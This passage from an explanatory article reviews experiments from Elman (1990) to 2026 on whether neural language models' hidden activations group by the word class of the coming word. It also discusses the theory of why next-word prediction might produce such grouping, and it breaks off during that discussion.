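# Do a language model's hidden activations cluster by the word class of the next word?

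## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which turn the words into long lists of numbers in the course of making a prediction. Since about 1990 researchers have searched those lists for signs of grammar, including whether they fall into groups according to the part of speech of the next word. For instance, a noun is likely after both "she opened the" and "he sat on a", so the numbers computed at those two points might be similar. The training text carries no part-of-speech labels, so the network would have to learn any such grouping by predicting words.

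The answer bears on whether grammatical categories can arise from prediction alone, an old dispute in the study of how children acquire a first language. It also bears on what researchers can prove about a network with a cluster plot, which shows each list of numbers as a dot coloured by its label.

### Predicting the next word

The *context* is the sequence of words the network has read when it makes a prediction. Its last word is the *current word*, and the word that actually follows in the text is the *coming word*. Given a context, the network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the *next-word distribution*. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined model and the context "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15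 and "that" 0.08, while words such as "of" and "wasn't" are very unlikely.

During training, a network makes such predictions on real text and is corrected. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. In the textbook's example, the penalty is about 0.82 if the next word is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that". A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to make that penalty slightly smaller, and moves on to the following word. The text supplies the right answers, and no step refers to nouns or verbs. A few networks must instead output a vector that stands for the next word, the *target vector*, and so produce no probabilities.

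Large language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but in Jurafsky and Martin's example the German word "Trägheit" (inertia) becomes three tokens. Anyone studying word classes in such a model has to decide how to match pieces to words.

### Hidden layers and activation vectors

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. An *activation vector* is the list of activations of all the units in one layer after the network has processed a context. A layer of 150 units therefore gives 150 numbers per context, and a network with several hidden layers gives several activation vectors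 per context.

Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry a memory along. The simplest version comes from Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). At each step the hidden layer receives the current word together with a copy of its own values from the step before. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin:

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W eₜ)

ŷₜ = softmax(V hₜ)

Here eₜ is a vector for the current word, hₜ is the activation vector, hₜ₋₁ is the activation vector one word earlier, and U, W and V are tables of weights. g is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each value, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Because hₜ₋₁ depends on the vector before it, hₜ can contain some information about every word read so far. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found that for strings from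 a small artificial grammar, the hidden layer encoded information about the whole path through the string, so far as it was relevant to prediction.

In practice, simple recurrent networks mainly retain information about recent words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory list and a set of gates, which are learned multipliers close to 0 or 1 that erase old information, admit new information or release what the next step needs. Designers can stack these layers and can also make them bidirectional by adding a second network that reads the same text from right to left. A bidirectional network still predicts the next word without seeing it, as long as the text it reads stops before that word.

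Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, have no step-by-step memory of this kind. Each token gets its own vector, which passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. In each block, attention computes a weighted sum of information from the current token and those before it, and the block adds the result to the vector. A mask hides later tokens, so the vector depends only on the context so far. After the last block, a final table of weights converts the vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into the next-word distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, say that the vector represents the current token in the early blocks and usually represents the following one in the highest blocks. If so, grouping by the next word could be weak in one block and strong in another.

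### What it means for vectors to cluster

An activation vector is also a point in space, with one coordinate per unit. An imaginary layer of two units might have the values 0.9 and 0.1 after "she opened the", 0.8 and 0.2 after "he sat on a", and 0.1 and 0.7 after "the children will". The straight-line distance between the first and second points is about 0.14, and the distance between the first and third is 1.0. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and the distance works the same way.

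Researchers use the word "cluster" for two procedures. In one, an algorithm groups the vectors by distance without seeing any labels, and the researcher then checks whether the groups correspond to anything in the grammar. In the other, the vectors are already labelled, and the researcher measures *class separation*, which is how much closer vectors with the same label lie to each other than to vectors with other labels. Classes can overlap heavily and still have different centres, so "the vectors cluster by word class" may describe anything from a faint tendency to groups with empty space between them.

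Either procedure can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, an early study of simple recurrent networks, grouped hidden activations using a wide variety of measures and found similar, linguistically sensible categories. These categories appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. If so, some of the pattern in a cluster plot may already be present in counts of which words follow which.

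### Word classes and tag sets

Word classes are the categories taught in school grammar, such as noun, verb and determiner. A Greek grammatical sketch from about 100 BC, usually credited to Dionysius Thrax, listed eight. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, linguists define these classes by the kinds of words a word appears next to and the endings it takes, since meaning is a poor guide. English nouns, for example, follow determiners and adjectives. Because word classes are defined partly by neighbouring words, a model that predicts neighbouring words has some chance of learning them.

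To label text by word class, a researcher needs a tag set, which is a fixed list of classes with a short code for each. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, designed for use across languages, has 17. Six are for open classes, which keep gaining members, such as nouns (NOUN), verbs (VERB) and adjectives (ADJ). Eight are for closed classes, whose membership is nearly fixed, such as determiners (DET), pronouns (PRON) and auxiliary verbs (AUX). The remaining three cover punctuation, symbols and anything that fits no other class. The Penn Treebank tag set, made for English, has 36 core tags and makes finer distinctions. For example, "eat", "ate" and "eating" are all VERB in the universal set but have three different tags in the Penn set. The choice of tag set affects any measurement of grouping, since vectors that separate well into nouns and verbs may not separate at all into past and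 present tense.

One of the textbook's examples looks like this in universal tags:

Janet/PROPN will/AUX back/VERB the/DET bill/NOUN

PROPN marks a proper noun; the textbook's figure gives Janet the more general tag NOUN. Tagging takes some work because the same word can take different tags. "Back" is a verb here, but Jurafsky and Martin list six Penn tags for it, including adjective ("a back seat"), noun ("in the back") and adverb ("twenty-one back then"). Only 14 to 15 percent of the distinct words in two large English collections are ambiguous in this way, but they make up 55 to 67 percent of running text because ambiguous words tend to be common.

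Automatic taggers use the surrounding sentence to resolve most of these cases. They agree with human annotators on about 97 percent of words, which is roughly how well people do. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag gets about 92 percent right, so a study that takes its labels from a word list has noticeably more wrong labels than one that uses a tagger, though both have some. Word classes also differ between languages. Korean words that translate English adjectives behave like a kind of verb, and some linguists deny that Tongan distinguishes nouns from verbs.

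### Three labels for one vector

A tagger gives a label to a word. An activation vector belongs to a context, and a researcher who wants to colour it by word class has to choose which word's class to use. There are three candidates:

- the *current-word label*, the class of the last word the network has read;
- the *coming-word label*, the class of the word that follows in the text;
- the *expected-class label*, the class to which the network's own next-word distribution gives the most probability.

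Adding the adjective "new" to the textbook sentence "Janet will back the bill" is enough to make them differ. The last column below is a plausible guess at what a model would predict, not output from a real one.

| Context | Current-word label | Coming-word label | Expected-class label (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet | PROPN | AUX | VERB |
| Janet will | AUX | VERB | VERB |
| Janet will back | VERB | DET | DET |
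| Janet will back the | DET | ADJ | NOUN |
| Janet will back the new | ADJ | NOUN | NOUN |

After "Janet will back the", the same activation vector can be labeled DET, ADJ or NOUN, depending on how the label is chosen. The label is DET if it comes from the last word the model read, "the", and ADJ if it comes from the next word in the text, "new". If it comes from the word class to which the model assigns the most probability, it might be NOUN, since "the" is directly followed by a noun more often than by an adjective.

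The original sentence, without "new", starts with the same four words. A network that reads from the beginning of the sentence therefore has the same activation vector at "the" in both versions, but the coming-word label is NOUN in one and ADJ in the other. Since one vector cannot be in two clusters, some mixing of coming-word labels is unavoidable in any text that is not fully predictable. A moderate class separation may be close to the best any network could reach.

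The expected-class label avoids this problem, since one context always yields one next-word distribution. The label is the class whose vocabulary words have the largest total probability. In the "so long and thanks for" example, "all", "the" and "that" give determiners a total of 0.85, against 0.15 for "your", which the textbook counts as a pronoun. Taking the class of the single most probable word is quicker but can give a different answer, because an adjective such as "new" may be the most probable word while thousands of nouns, each with a tiny probability, have a larger total. Both methods also need a class for each vocabulary word outside any sentence. This is hard to assign for "back" and even for "that", which is counted as a determiner here but is a pronoun in "thanks for that". A more serious weakness is that the network computes its distribution from the last activation vector,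 so in the last layer the vector and its expected-class label cannot be independent.

Published studies have used different labels, and their plots can look alike. Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, plotted each word of a small artificial language as a point coloured by that word's own class. Elman also named his vectors after the current word. Surendra, Schilling and colleagues (2023), in *Word class representations spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, used coming-word labels for a network they trained on a German novel. The expected-class label has a precursor in Elman's observation that his network was often wrong about the exact next word but predicted fairly well how likely each class of words was.

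Groupings are easiest to find with current-word labels. The network receives the current word as input, so contexts ending in "the" may have similar vectors even before training. Prediction can also contribute, because words that lead to similar predictions end up with similar representations, as McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*. A plot coloured by current word doesn't show which of these causes produced a grouping. Testing whether activation vectors group by what comes next requires coming-word or expected-class labels, and a grouping by either must also appear among contexts that end in different words.

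## Four experiments, from 1990 to 2026

Most of the direct evidence comes from four experiments, all of which found some grouping by word class. Elman ran the first in 1990. In 1992, Nick Chater and Peter Conkey repeated it with different labels in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*. In 2023, Surendra and colleagues used a German novel instead of the artificial language of the earlier work. *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language* (Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) used English Wikipedia. The experiments differ in what each vector represents and in which word's class is used to label it.

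| Experiment | What one vector stands for | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | The average hidden activation vector over all contexts that end in a given word | The current word |
| Chater and Conkey | The same average, and also the average over all contexts that come just before a given word | The current word in one tree, the coming word in another |
| Surendra and colleagues | The activation vector of a single nine-word context | The class of the coming word |
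| Immertreu and colleagues | The network's output for a single input word | The class of that input word |

### Elman's artificial language

Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling in templates from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. Every template starts with a noun followed by a verb, and some add a second noun. For example, the template of a noun for a human, a verb of eating and a noun for food could give "woman eat cookie". The language has no determiners, adjectives or word endings.

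Elman joined the sentences into one stream of 27,354 words without marking where each sentence ended. For example, part of the stream reads "man break car boy move girl eat bread", and the network's input did not show that "car" ends one sentence and "boy" starts the next.

The network received each word as a one-hot code, a list of 31 digits with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. All these codes are equally far apart, so the code for "cat" is no closer to that for "dog" than to that for "smash". Any similarity between "cat" and "dog" inside the network had to come from the order of the words. The network was a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units, trained to output the code of the next word over six passes through the stream.

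Nobody could predict this stream exactly, because the program chose words at random within each template. Elman therefore calculated how often each word followed a given sentence beginning and compared the network's outputs with those frequencies. The network had learned them quite well, with a root-mean-square error of 0.053 and an average cosine of 0.916, where 1 means the proportions are exactly right. Measured against the single word that came next, the error was 0.88, hardly better than the 1.0 that a network gets by always outputting zeros, because the frequencies leave the next word uncertain.

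Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and saved the hidden activation vector at every word. He averaged the vectors that had the same current word, which gave 29 vectors, one per word. A hierarchical clustering algorithm arranged them in a tree by joining the most similar vectors first and then joining the resulting groups.

The tree's main division was between nouns and verbs. The verbs formed separate groups according to whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Food and breakable things also had their own groups. The network separated large animals from small ones, although it had no information about size. In the generated sentences, lions, monsters and dragons smash things and eat people, while mice do not. When Elman replaced "man" with an invented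 word, "zog", the new word took the same position in the tree.

All of these groups consist of averages. Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could create such groups even without learning, so Elman also clustered the individual vectors. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and every vector lay in the branch of its current word.

The word the network had just read therefore had the strongest influence on these vectors. Within the branch for "boy", however, Elman found that most occurrences at the start of a sentence lay together, and so did most of those at the end. The branch for "girl" had the same two groups.

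Elman attributed the sentence-final groups to similarities in the preceding words. In this language, though, the split also matches the class of the next word. The next word is a verb when "boy" starts a sentence, and the noun that opens the following sentence when "boy" ends one. The current word is the same in all these contexts, so it cannot have caused the split. The earlier words could have caused it, since a sentence-final "boy" always comes right after a verb. Elman showed this pattern for only some occurrences of two words and did not measure how cleanly the groups separated.

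### Chater and Conkey's change of labels

Chater and Conkey generated text from Elman's grammar and trained a network with the same number of hidden units as his. Their network learned the odds less accurately, with an error of about 0.2 compared with 0.05 for Elman's. They suspected that the input code caused the difference, because they used a one-hot code, with one bit per word, and believed Elman had used random patterns of bits. But Elman's paper also describes one bit per word, so the code probably does not explain the difference.

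They first followed Elman's procedure and averaged the hidden vectors by current word. Nouns and verbs separated poorly, and different kinds of noun and verb were mixed together. They described this network as typical of those they trained, which suggests that Elman's tidy tree does not appear in every network of this design.

Chater and Conkey then averaged the same vectors by the word the network had to predict. For "cookie", Elman's method collects the vectors that the network computes just after reading the word, while the new method collects those it computes just before the word arrives, typically after "eat". The new tree was much better. It separated nouns from verbs, kinds of noun from each other and, somewhat less precisely, kinds of verb. Chater and Conkey call the label both the "predicted" word and the "target" word. "Target" suggests that they used the word that actually followed,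 not the network's best guess, which would make it a coming-word label.

A third method gave a tree of about the same quality. For each word, Chater and Conkey averaged the changes in the hidden vector that occurred when the network read that word.

They had expected the next word to work better as a label, because the hidden layer has to hold any earlier input that matters for the prediction, and the current word is only part of that. Elman's templates suggest a more specific reason. "Cookie" and "sleep", which takes no object, both come only at the end of a sentence. A new sentence follows either one, so the probabilities for the next word are the same. A network that grouped contexts purely by what comes next would put "cookie" and "sleep" together.

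In a tree labelled by current word, grouping "cookie" with "sleep" looks like a failure to tell nouns from verbs. In a tree labelled by coming word, the two are far apart, because "cookie" comes after "eat" and "sleep" comes after a noun such as "woman". Activation vectors that mainly reflect the next-word odds may therefore produce a poor tree when labelled by current word and a good one when labelled by coming word. Elman's network did separate "cookie" from "sleep", so its vectors must have kept more information about the current word, or about the words before it, than those odds require.

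Chater and Conkey's last step was to leave out the network. For each of the 29 words, they calculated from the text how likely every other word was to come next, and they clustered these lists of probabilities directly. The tree looked very similar to the one from hidden vectors averaged by current word. The other two methods have counterparts of this kind as well:

- For vectors averaged by coming word, the counterpart is a list of how likely each word is to come *before* the word in question.
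- For changes in the hidden vector, it is the change in next-word probabilities that a word brings about.

Chater and Conkey reported similar results for both. They concluded that the network was picking up statistics of the text, and that the text's structure, not the network's design, limited how good the clusters could be. They also predicted that a more powerful training method would produce much the same clusters.

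This match between network and text is the most important result of the early work, but the evidence for it has limits. Chater and Conkey compared the trees by eye and didn't measure how closely they matched. They also worked with averages, so their better tree doesn't show whether individual contexts group by the class of the next word. And in a language of 29 words and very short sentences, simple counts of neighbouring words capture most of what there is to learn. In ordinary text, nearly every sequence of nine words occurs only once, so counting what followed that exact sequence would be useless, and a network has to treat different sequences alike.

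### A German novel

Surendra and colleagues addressed both problems by using natural text and individual contexts. Their text was *Gut gegen Nordwind*, a 2006 novel in emails by the Austrian writer Daniel Glattauer. It has 40,460 words, 6,117 of them distinct. They removed the punctuation and the recurring email headings, replaced every number with the same word and changed all letters to lower case. The last step matters because German capitalizes every noun, which would reveal its word class.

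Their network received each word as a vector of 384 numbers from spaCy, a software library for processing text, rather than as a one-hot code. Such vectors generally reflect how words are used in large collections of text, so words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Elman had deliberately kept this information out of the input.

The network received nine consecutive words and had to output the 384-number vector of the tenth. It consisted of:

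- four bidirectional LSTM layers, with 128, 128, 64 and 64 units;
- a layer that arranges the resulting values in a single list;
- an output layer with 384 units.

The network processed only the nine given words, in both directions. The training loss was the mean squared error between the output and the target vector. Surendra and colleagues trained the network on chapters 1 to 7 for a hundred passes and kept chapters 8 and 9 for testing.

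After training, they fed the network nine-word sequences from the test chapters and recorded the activations in each layer. They then used multidimensional scaling to plot each sequence as a dot on a plane, keeping the distances between dots as close as possible to the distances between the activation vectors. They coloured each dot by the tenth word's class, which spaCy's tagger had assigned from 13 classes.

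The colours were mixed at random in layer 1, but the dots formed clear groups by colour in the last layer. The generalized discrimination value (GDV), a score that becomes more negative as classes separate, fell from the input side of the network to the output side.

Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether hidden activations cluster by what comes next. It used single contexts, labels for the next word, and text the network had not seen in training. But the answer depends on what "last layer" means.

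Surendra and colleagues present their analysis as one of hidden layers, but the well-grouped dots are most probably the network's output, which is its predictions of the tenth word's vector. They describe the GDV curve as running from input to output. In the source files of their preprint, the image of the last layer is numbered 6, and the network has six layers only if the output layer is counted.

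If so, the result is weaker than it looks. If the spaCy vectors of nouns already lie close together and the network's guesses are roughly right, its guesses for nouns will also lie close together, whatever its hidden layers look like. The preprint is also inconsistent about those layers. According to the caption of the GDV curve, grouping becomes stronger from layer to layer, but according to the discussion, it is evident only in the last layer. The text gives no GDV values that could resolve this.

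Several comparisons are missing from the preprint as well. Surendra and colleagues did not:

- measure the same network before training;
- measure how well the target vectors group by class on their own;
- check whether contexts in the same group simply end in the same word;
- report how often the network predicted the right word.

Layer 1 makes up for this slightly, because its dots form no visible groups even though the network has already received all nine input words. But shared words could still produce groups in later layers, which may give the ninth word much more weight than layer 1 does.

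The conference version appeared in the proceedings of ICMLA, a machine learning conference held in Florida in December 2023. The same group published an extended version as a chapter in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Applications*, edited by Onyekpe, Palade and Wani (2025). In a press release (*Study*, 2025), the group's university, FAU in Erlangen, mentions a second network, trained on Douglas Adams's English novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, with similar results.

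Finding the grouping in a second novel, in a second language, makes it less likely to be an accident of one book. In the same press release, Patrick Krauss, one of the researchers, describes the number of exactly predicted words as remarkably high, but FAU gives no percentage and mentions no comparison with an untrained network.

### Successor distributions from Wikipedia

Krauss and Achim Schilling also took part in the fourth experiment, which grew out of their work on a much smaller language. In *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, they and their colleagues had represented each of 40 artificial words by the probabilities of the words that could follow it. The words formed dense, clearly separated groups by class, both with the language's true probabilities and with those a network had learned. Chater and Conkey's comparison had given a similar result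 thirty years earlier.

Immertreu and colleagues extended this approach to real English. Their network predicts a *successor representation*, an idea that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 for learning systems that move from one state to another. Applied to language, it describes which words tend to come after a given word, and it counts near words more than distant ones:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

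Here s is the current word and s′ is any word that may come later. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if s′ appears in the given position and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the text. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the prediction reaches. The next word has weight 1, the one after it γ, the third γ², and so on.

For γ = 0.2, the next word receives 80 percent of the weight and the word after it 16 percent, so the result is close to an ordinary next-word distribution. For γ = 0.8, the next word receives 20 percent, and about 11 percent goes to words more than ten positions ahead.

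The training text was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens. The vocabulary was the 20,000 most frequent words. Immertreu and colleagues replaced rarer words with placeholders, such as one for unknown nouns, which added some word-class information to the training text. For each input word, the network produced three distributions over the vocabulary, one each for γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Training compared each distribution with a target that combined the words that followed and the network's own earlier estimates.

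The network takes one word at a time as input and keeps no memory of earlier words, so its prediction after "bank" is the same in an article about rivers as in one about money. Everything it could learn would therefore fit in a large table of how often each word follows any given word at each distance.

Immertreu and colleagues took the 200 most frequent nouns, 200 most frequent verbs and 200 most frequent adjectives, and labelled each word with the class that a tagger had most often given it in the text. An algorithm then sorted the 600 predicted distributions into three groups without access to the labels. One group was 89 percent adjectives, one 91 percent verbs and one 85 percent nouns. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, reached 0.66. A second clustering algorithm gave almost the same result. The researchers also plotted the words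 before training and found a shapeless cloud, but they reported no scores for that plot.

A larger set of 1,377 words from 13 classes was harder to sort. The index peaked at about 0.40 when the number of groups was close to the number of classes. Part of the drop may come from unequal class sizes. Six classes had 200 words each, while determiners had 13 and particles had 4.

In both sets, agreement fell as γ rose, whichever algorithm and number of groups the researchers chose. This is consistent with defining word classes by neighbouring words. Predictions that reach further ahead include more words related to the article's topic, which are less informative about grammar.

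When the algorithm divided the 600 nouns, verbs and adjectives into 30 smaller groups, 24 of the groups had at least 80 percent of their words from one class. Units of measurement such as "km" and "mph" formed one group, and verbs such as "said", "stated" and "found" formed another. The word classes thus divide into finer groups, much as in Elman's tree.

The groups that mix word classes are more informative about what comes next. The table below shows four of the 13 groups into which the larger set was divided. The last column is an inference from ordinary English, not a finding of the study.

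| Words that ended up together | Classes | What often comes next |
|---|---|---|
| that, because, whether; said, believed, claimed | Words that introduce a clause; verbs of reporting | The start of a clause |
| prepositions; created, followed, removed | Prepositions; verbs | A noun phrase such as "the city" |
| several, many, some; two, three, five | Words of quantity; numerals | A plural noun |
| they; often, never; must, should | Pronouns; adverbs; auxiliaries | A verb |

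Immertreu and colleagues see constructions in these groups. They think "said" and "that" belong together because a verb of reporting introduces a clause that begins with "that". A simpler possible explanation is that the network represents each word by its successors, so two words end up close together when similar words follow them. For example, "he was late" can follow both "she said" and "because". "That" often follows "said", but this alone would not make their successors similar.

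Under the simpler explanation, the mixed groups correctly sort words by the class that is likely to come next. The study labels each word by its own class, and by that standard the group with "they", "often" and "must" is the least pure, since pronouns, its largest class, make up only a third of it. If the words were labeled by the class likely to come next, the same group might be one of the purest. Immertreu and colleagues did not try such labels. They tested whether a word's class can be recovered from what follows it, which is the reverse of testing whether contexts group by the class of the next word.

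Their figures closest to the second question describe how the prediction passes from one group to another. Among predictions that stay within the 600 nouns, verbs and adjectives, 67 percent of the adjective group's weight goes to nouns and 7 percent to verbs. For the noun group, 52 percent goes to verbs and 32 percent to other nouns. For the verb group, 47 percent goes to nouns, 40 percent to adjectives and 13 percent to other verbs. Their discussion section gives different values for some of these figures, such as 60 percent instead of 67 for adjectives to nouns and 1 percent instead of 13 for verbs to other verbs, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the general pattern is what English grammar would suggest.

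One advantage over the German study is that every point stands for a different word, so no two points can lie close together just because they share a current word. But the vectors are the network's predictions, not activations from a hidden layer, so some grouping by the expected class of the next word is almost guaranteed. The experiment did show that these predictions also sort most common nouns, verbs and adjectives into the classes a tagger would give them.

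## Why a next-word predictor should group contexts this way

A network that predicts words well must favour nouns after both "she opened the" and "he sat on a". Good prediction alone therefore implies some grouping by the class of the next word. How much it implies depends on the network's output, which is a word vector in the German study and probabilities in most language models.

### When the output is a word vector

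Suppose a network reads a context c and outputs a vector y. The penalty is the squared distance between y and v, the vector of the word that follows. Many words could follow, so the best y is the one with the smallest average penalty. Let m be the average of the vectors of all possible coming words, each weighted by its probability after c. The average penalty then has two parts:

E‖v − y‖² = ‖m − y‖² + E‖v − m‖²

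The network can't change the last term, which only measures how varied the possible words are. The other term is zero when y = m, so the best output is the average vector. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses the same result for a model that generates text from word vectors.

The words in this average can be sorted by class:

m(c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · μₖ(c)

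Here P(k | c) is the probability that the next word belongs to class k, and μₖ(c) is the average vector of the words in that class, weighted by how likely each one is after c.

In a simplified case, each word vector is a single number, every next word is a noun or a verb, and nouns average +1 and verbs −1 in every context. If the probability of a noun is 0.9, the best output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If it is 0.2, the best output is −0.6. The network can place both contexts correctly without predicting which noun or verb will come next.

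Labelling each context by the class of the word that actually came next makes this grouping look weaker than it is. If the two kinds of context are equally common, 18 percent of the contexts labelled "noun" have the output −0.6, because a noun followed even though a verb was more likely. The average output is 0.55 for contexts labelled "noun" and −0.44 for those labelled "verb". These averages are closer together than 0.8 and −0.6, even though the network predicts as well as possible.

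The vector 0.8 may not belong to any actual word. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) points out that the average of several plausible continuations may not match any of them. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) avoids squared error because it blends different continuations into one vector. This blending hurts text generation but helps grouping by class, because it averages out differences between individual words.

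In real text, μₖ(c) varies with the context. The likely nouns after "she drank the" are drinks, and after "he sat on the" they are mostly furniture, so the best outputs for the two contexts differ. A network that had learned only the class probabilities would use the same average noun vector for both. Its groups would be tighter than those of a better network, so tight groups are not a sign of good prediction.

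Surendra and colleagues also trained with squared error, so their network's outputs should approach this average. How well the outputs group by class depends on both the spaCy vectors and what the network learned from the novel.

### When the output is a set of probabilities

In a network with a softmax output, the score of word w is the dot product of the activation vector h(c) and an output vector o(w), which is the row of the final weight table that belongs to w. To compute a dot product, one multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. For any two words w and u, softmax then gives

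log [P(w | c) / P(u | c)] = (o(w) − o(u)) · h(c)

If two contexts c₁ and c₂ have exactly the same next-word distribution, the left side is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(o(w) − o(u)) · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0 for every pair of words.

The two activation vectors can therefore differ only in directions at right angles to every difference between output vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that differences in these directions don't affect the prediction.

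Elman's network had 150 hidden units but only 31 outputs, so its activation vectors could vary in at least 119 independent directions without changing the output. The network could therefore give "cookie" and "sleep" different activation vectors even though the same words follow both.

Large language models usually have far more tokens in their vocabulary than units in their last hidden layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. With that many tokens, the differences between output vectors can easily span the whole vector space. If they do, two contexts with the same next-word distribution must have the same vector in the last hidden layer.

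The result is weaker for distributions that are only similar, because the formula contains the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If the probability of a noun rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the only alternative is a verb, the logarithm changes by about 3.6. If one of two extremely rare words goes from being as likely as the other to 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm changes by 6.9, even though the prediction is practically the same. Two contexts can therefore have nearly the same probabilities and quite different vectors. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can make almost identical predictions and still arrange their contexts very differently.

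The formula also doesn't determine whether contexts followed by *different* nouns lie close together. For example, "He fed the" might lead to "dog" and "he ate the" to "cake". The two contexts' activation vectors will be similar if the output vectors of nouns have something in common. Softmax doesn't require this, so it depends on training.

### Why earlier layers have more freedom

Both calculations apply to the end of the network. Earlier layers only have to pass on enough information for later layers to make the prediction. "She opened the" and "he sat on a" could have very different vectors in layer 1 and similar ones in the last layer, because the layers in between can turn different inputs into similar outputs.

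In a plain chain of layers, two contexts with different predictions must have different vectors at every stage, but those vectors don't have to be far apart or grouped by class. In a transformer, the vectors at a single position don't even have to differ, because later blocks can collect information from the vectors of earlier words. The mixed colours in layer 1 of the German network are therefore unsurprising. Clear groups in a middle layer would be more informative because good prediction doesn't guarantee them, and only measurements on real transformers can show whether they exist.

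### How training could bring noun contexts together

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) studied what training does to the last layer. It assumed that the network can map each context to any vector, that these vectors have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, and that training continues until the loss is as low as the text allows.

Under these assumptions, the scores split into two parts. One stays finite and sets the right proportions among the words that follow a context in the training text. The other keeps growing and pushes the scores of those words above the scores of words that never follow it. The growing part depends on which words follow, not on how often. As it comes to dominate, the activations for contexts followed by the same set of words end up pointing in the same direction, even if the proportions differ.

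They tested this on small transformers trained on extracts from TinyStories, simple children's stories written by language models. One network had 4 layers, a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. As predicted, contexts with the same possible next words had aligned activation vectors. So did contexts with similar sets of possible next words, such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She". The output vectors of words also tended to group by grammatical category. For example, "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar vectors, as did "clever", "fat" and "furry".

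In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) explain how such categories could arise. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then centre the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries.

Singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern gives every word and every context a positive or negative weight, and has a singular value that measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In the theory, these patterns approximately determine where the trained network places words and contexts.

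An invented example with four words and six contexts shows how this works. The numbers are each context's coordinates on two of the patterns.

| Context | Words that follow | Nouns against verbs | "Dog" against "cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| she saw the | dog, cake | 1 | 0 |
| he fed the | dog | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| he ate the | cake | 0.5 | −0.71 |
| they will | run, sleep | −1 | 0 |
| watch me | run | −0.5 | 0 |
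| let me | sleep | −0.5 | 0 |

The noun–verb pattern has a singular value of 1.73, while the "dog"–"cake" pattern and a similar pattern for "run" and "sleep" each have a value of 1. "He fed the" and "he ate the" have no following word in common, but they have the same coordinate on the noun–verb pattern. "She saw the" links them because it can precede either noun. Without that context and "they will", all three patterns would have the same singular value.

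Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that a network learns patterns with larger singular values sooner. In a simplified version of training with squared error, the time needed is inversely proportional to the singular value. In the example, the network would learn to separate nouns from verbs in 58 percent of the time it needs to separate "dog" from "cake". At that point, "he fed the" and "he ate the" would have nearly the same vector. The two vectors would move apart later, as the network learned which noun fits which context.

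The real texts they analysed had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six words. Single patterns were hard to interpret, but when the signs of the five to seven strongest patterns were combined, some of the groups were recognizable categories, such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Groups of contexts matched groups of words. For example, contexts ending in phrases like "want to" had the same signs as infinitives, and those with "was so" or "was very" had the same signs as adjectives.

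This is close to grouping contexts by the class of the next word. However, Zhao and Thrampoulidis present selected groups as word clouds and don't measure how well all contexts separate by class. For these texts, they computed the patterns directly from the table, not from a trained network. The groups therefore show that the structure is in the text, while the theory and small experiments link it to a network.

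Most large language models also differ from the case the theory describes, because they have more vocabulary entries than units in the last layer and their training ends well before the loss reaches its minimum.

### Contexts that occur only once

A more basic difficulty is that nearly all long contexts occur only once in the training text, so each is followed by a single word. There may then be no context like "she saw the" that appears before both "dog" and "cake" and links them.

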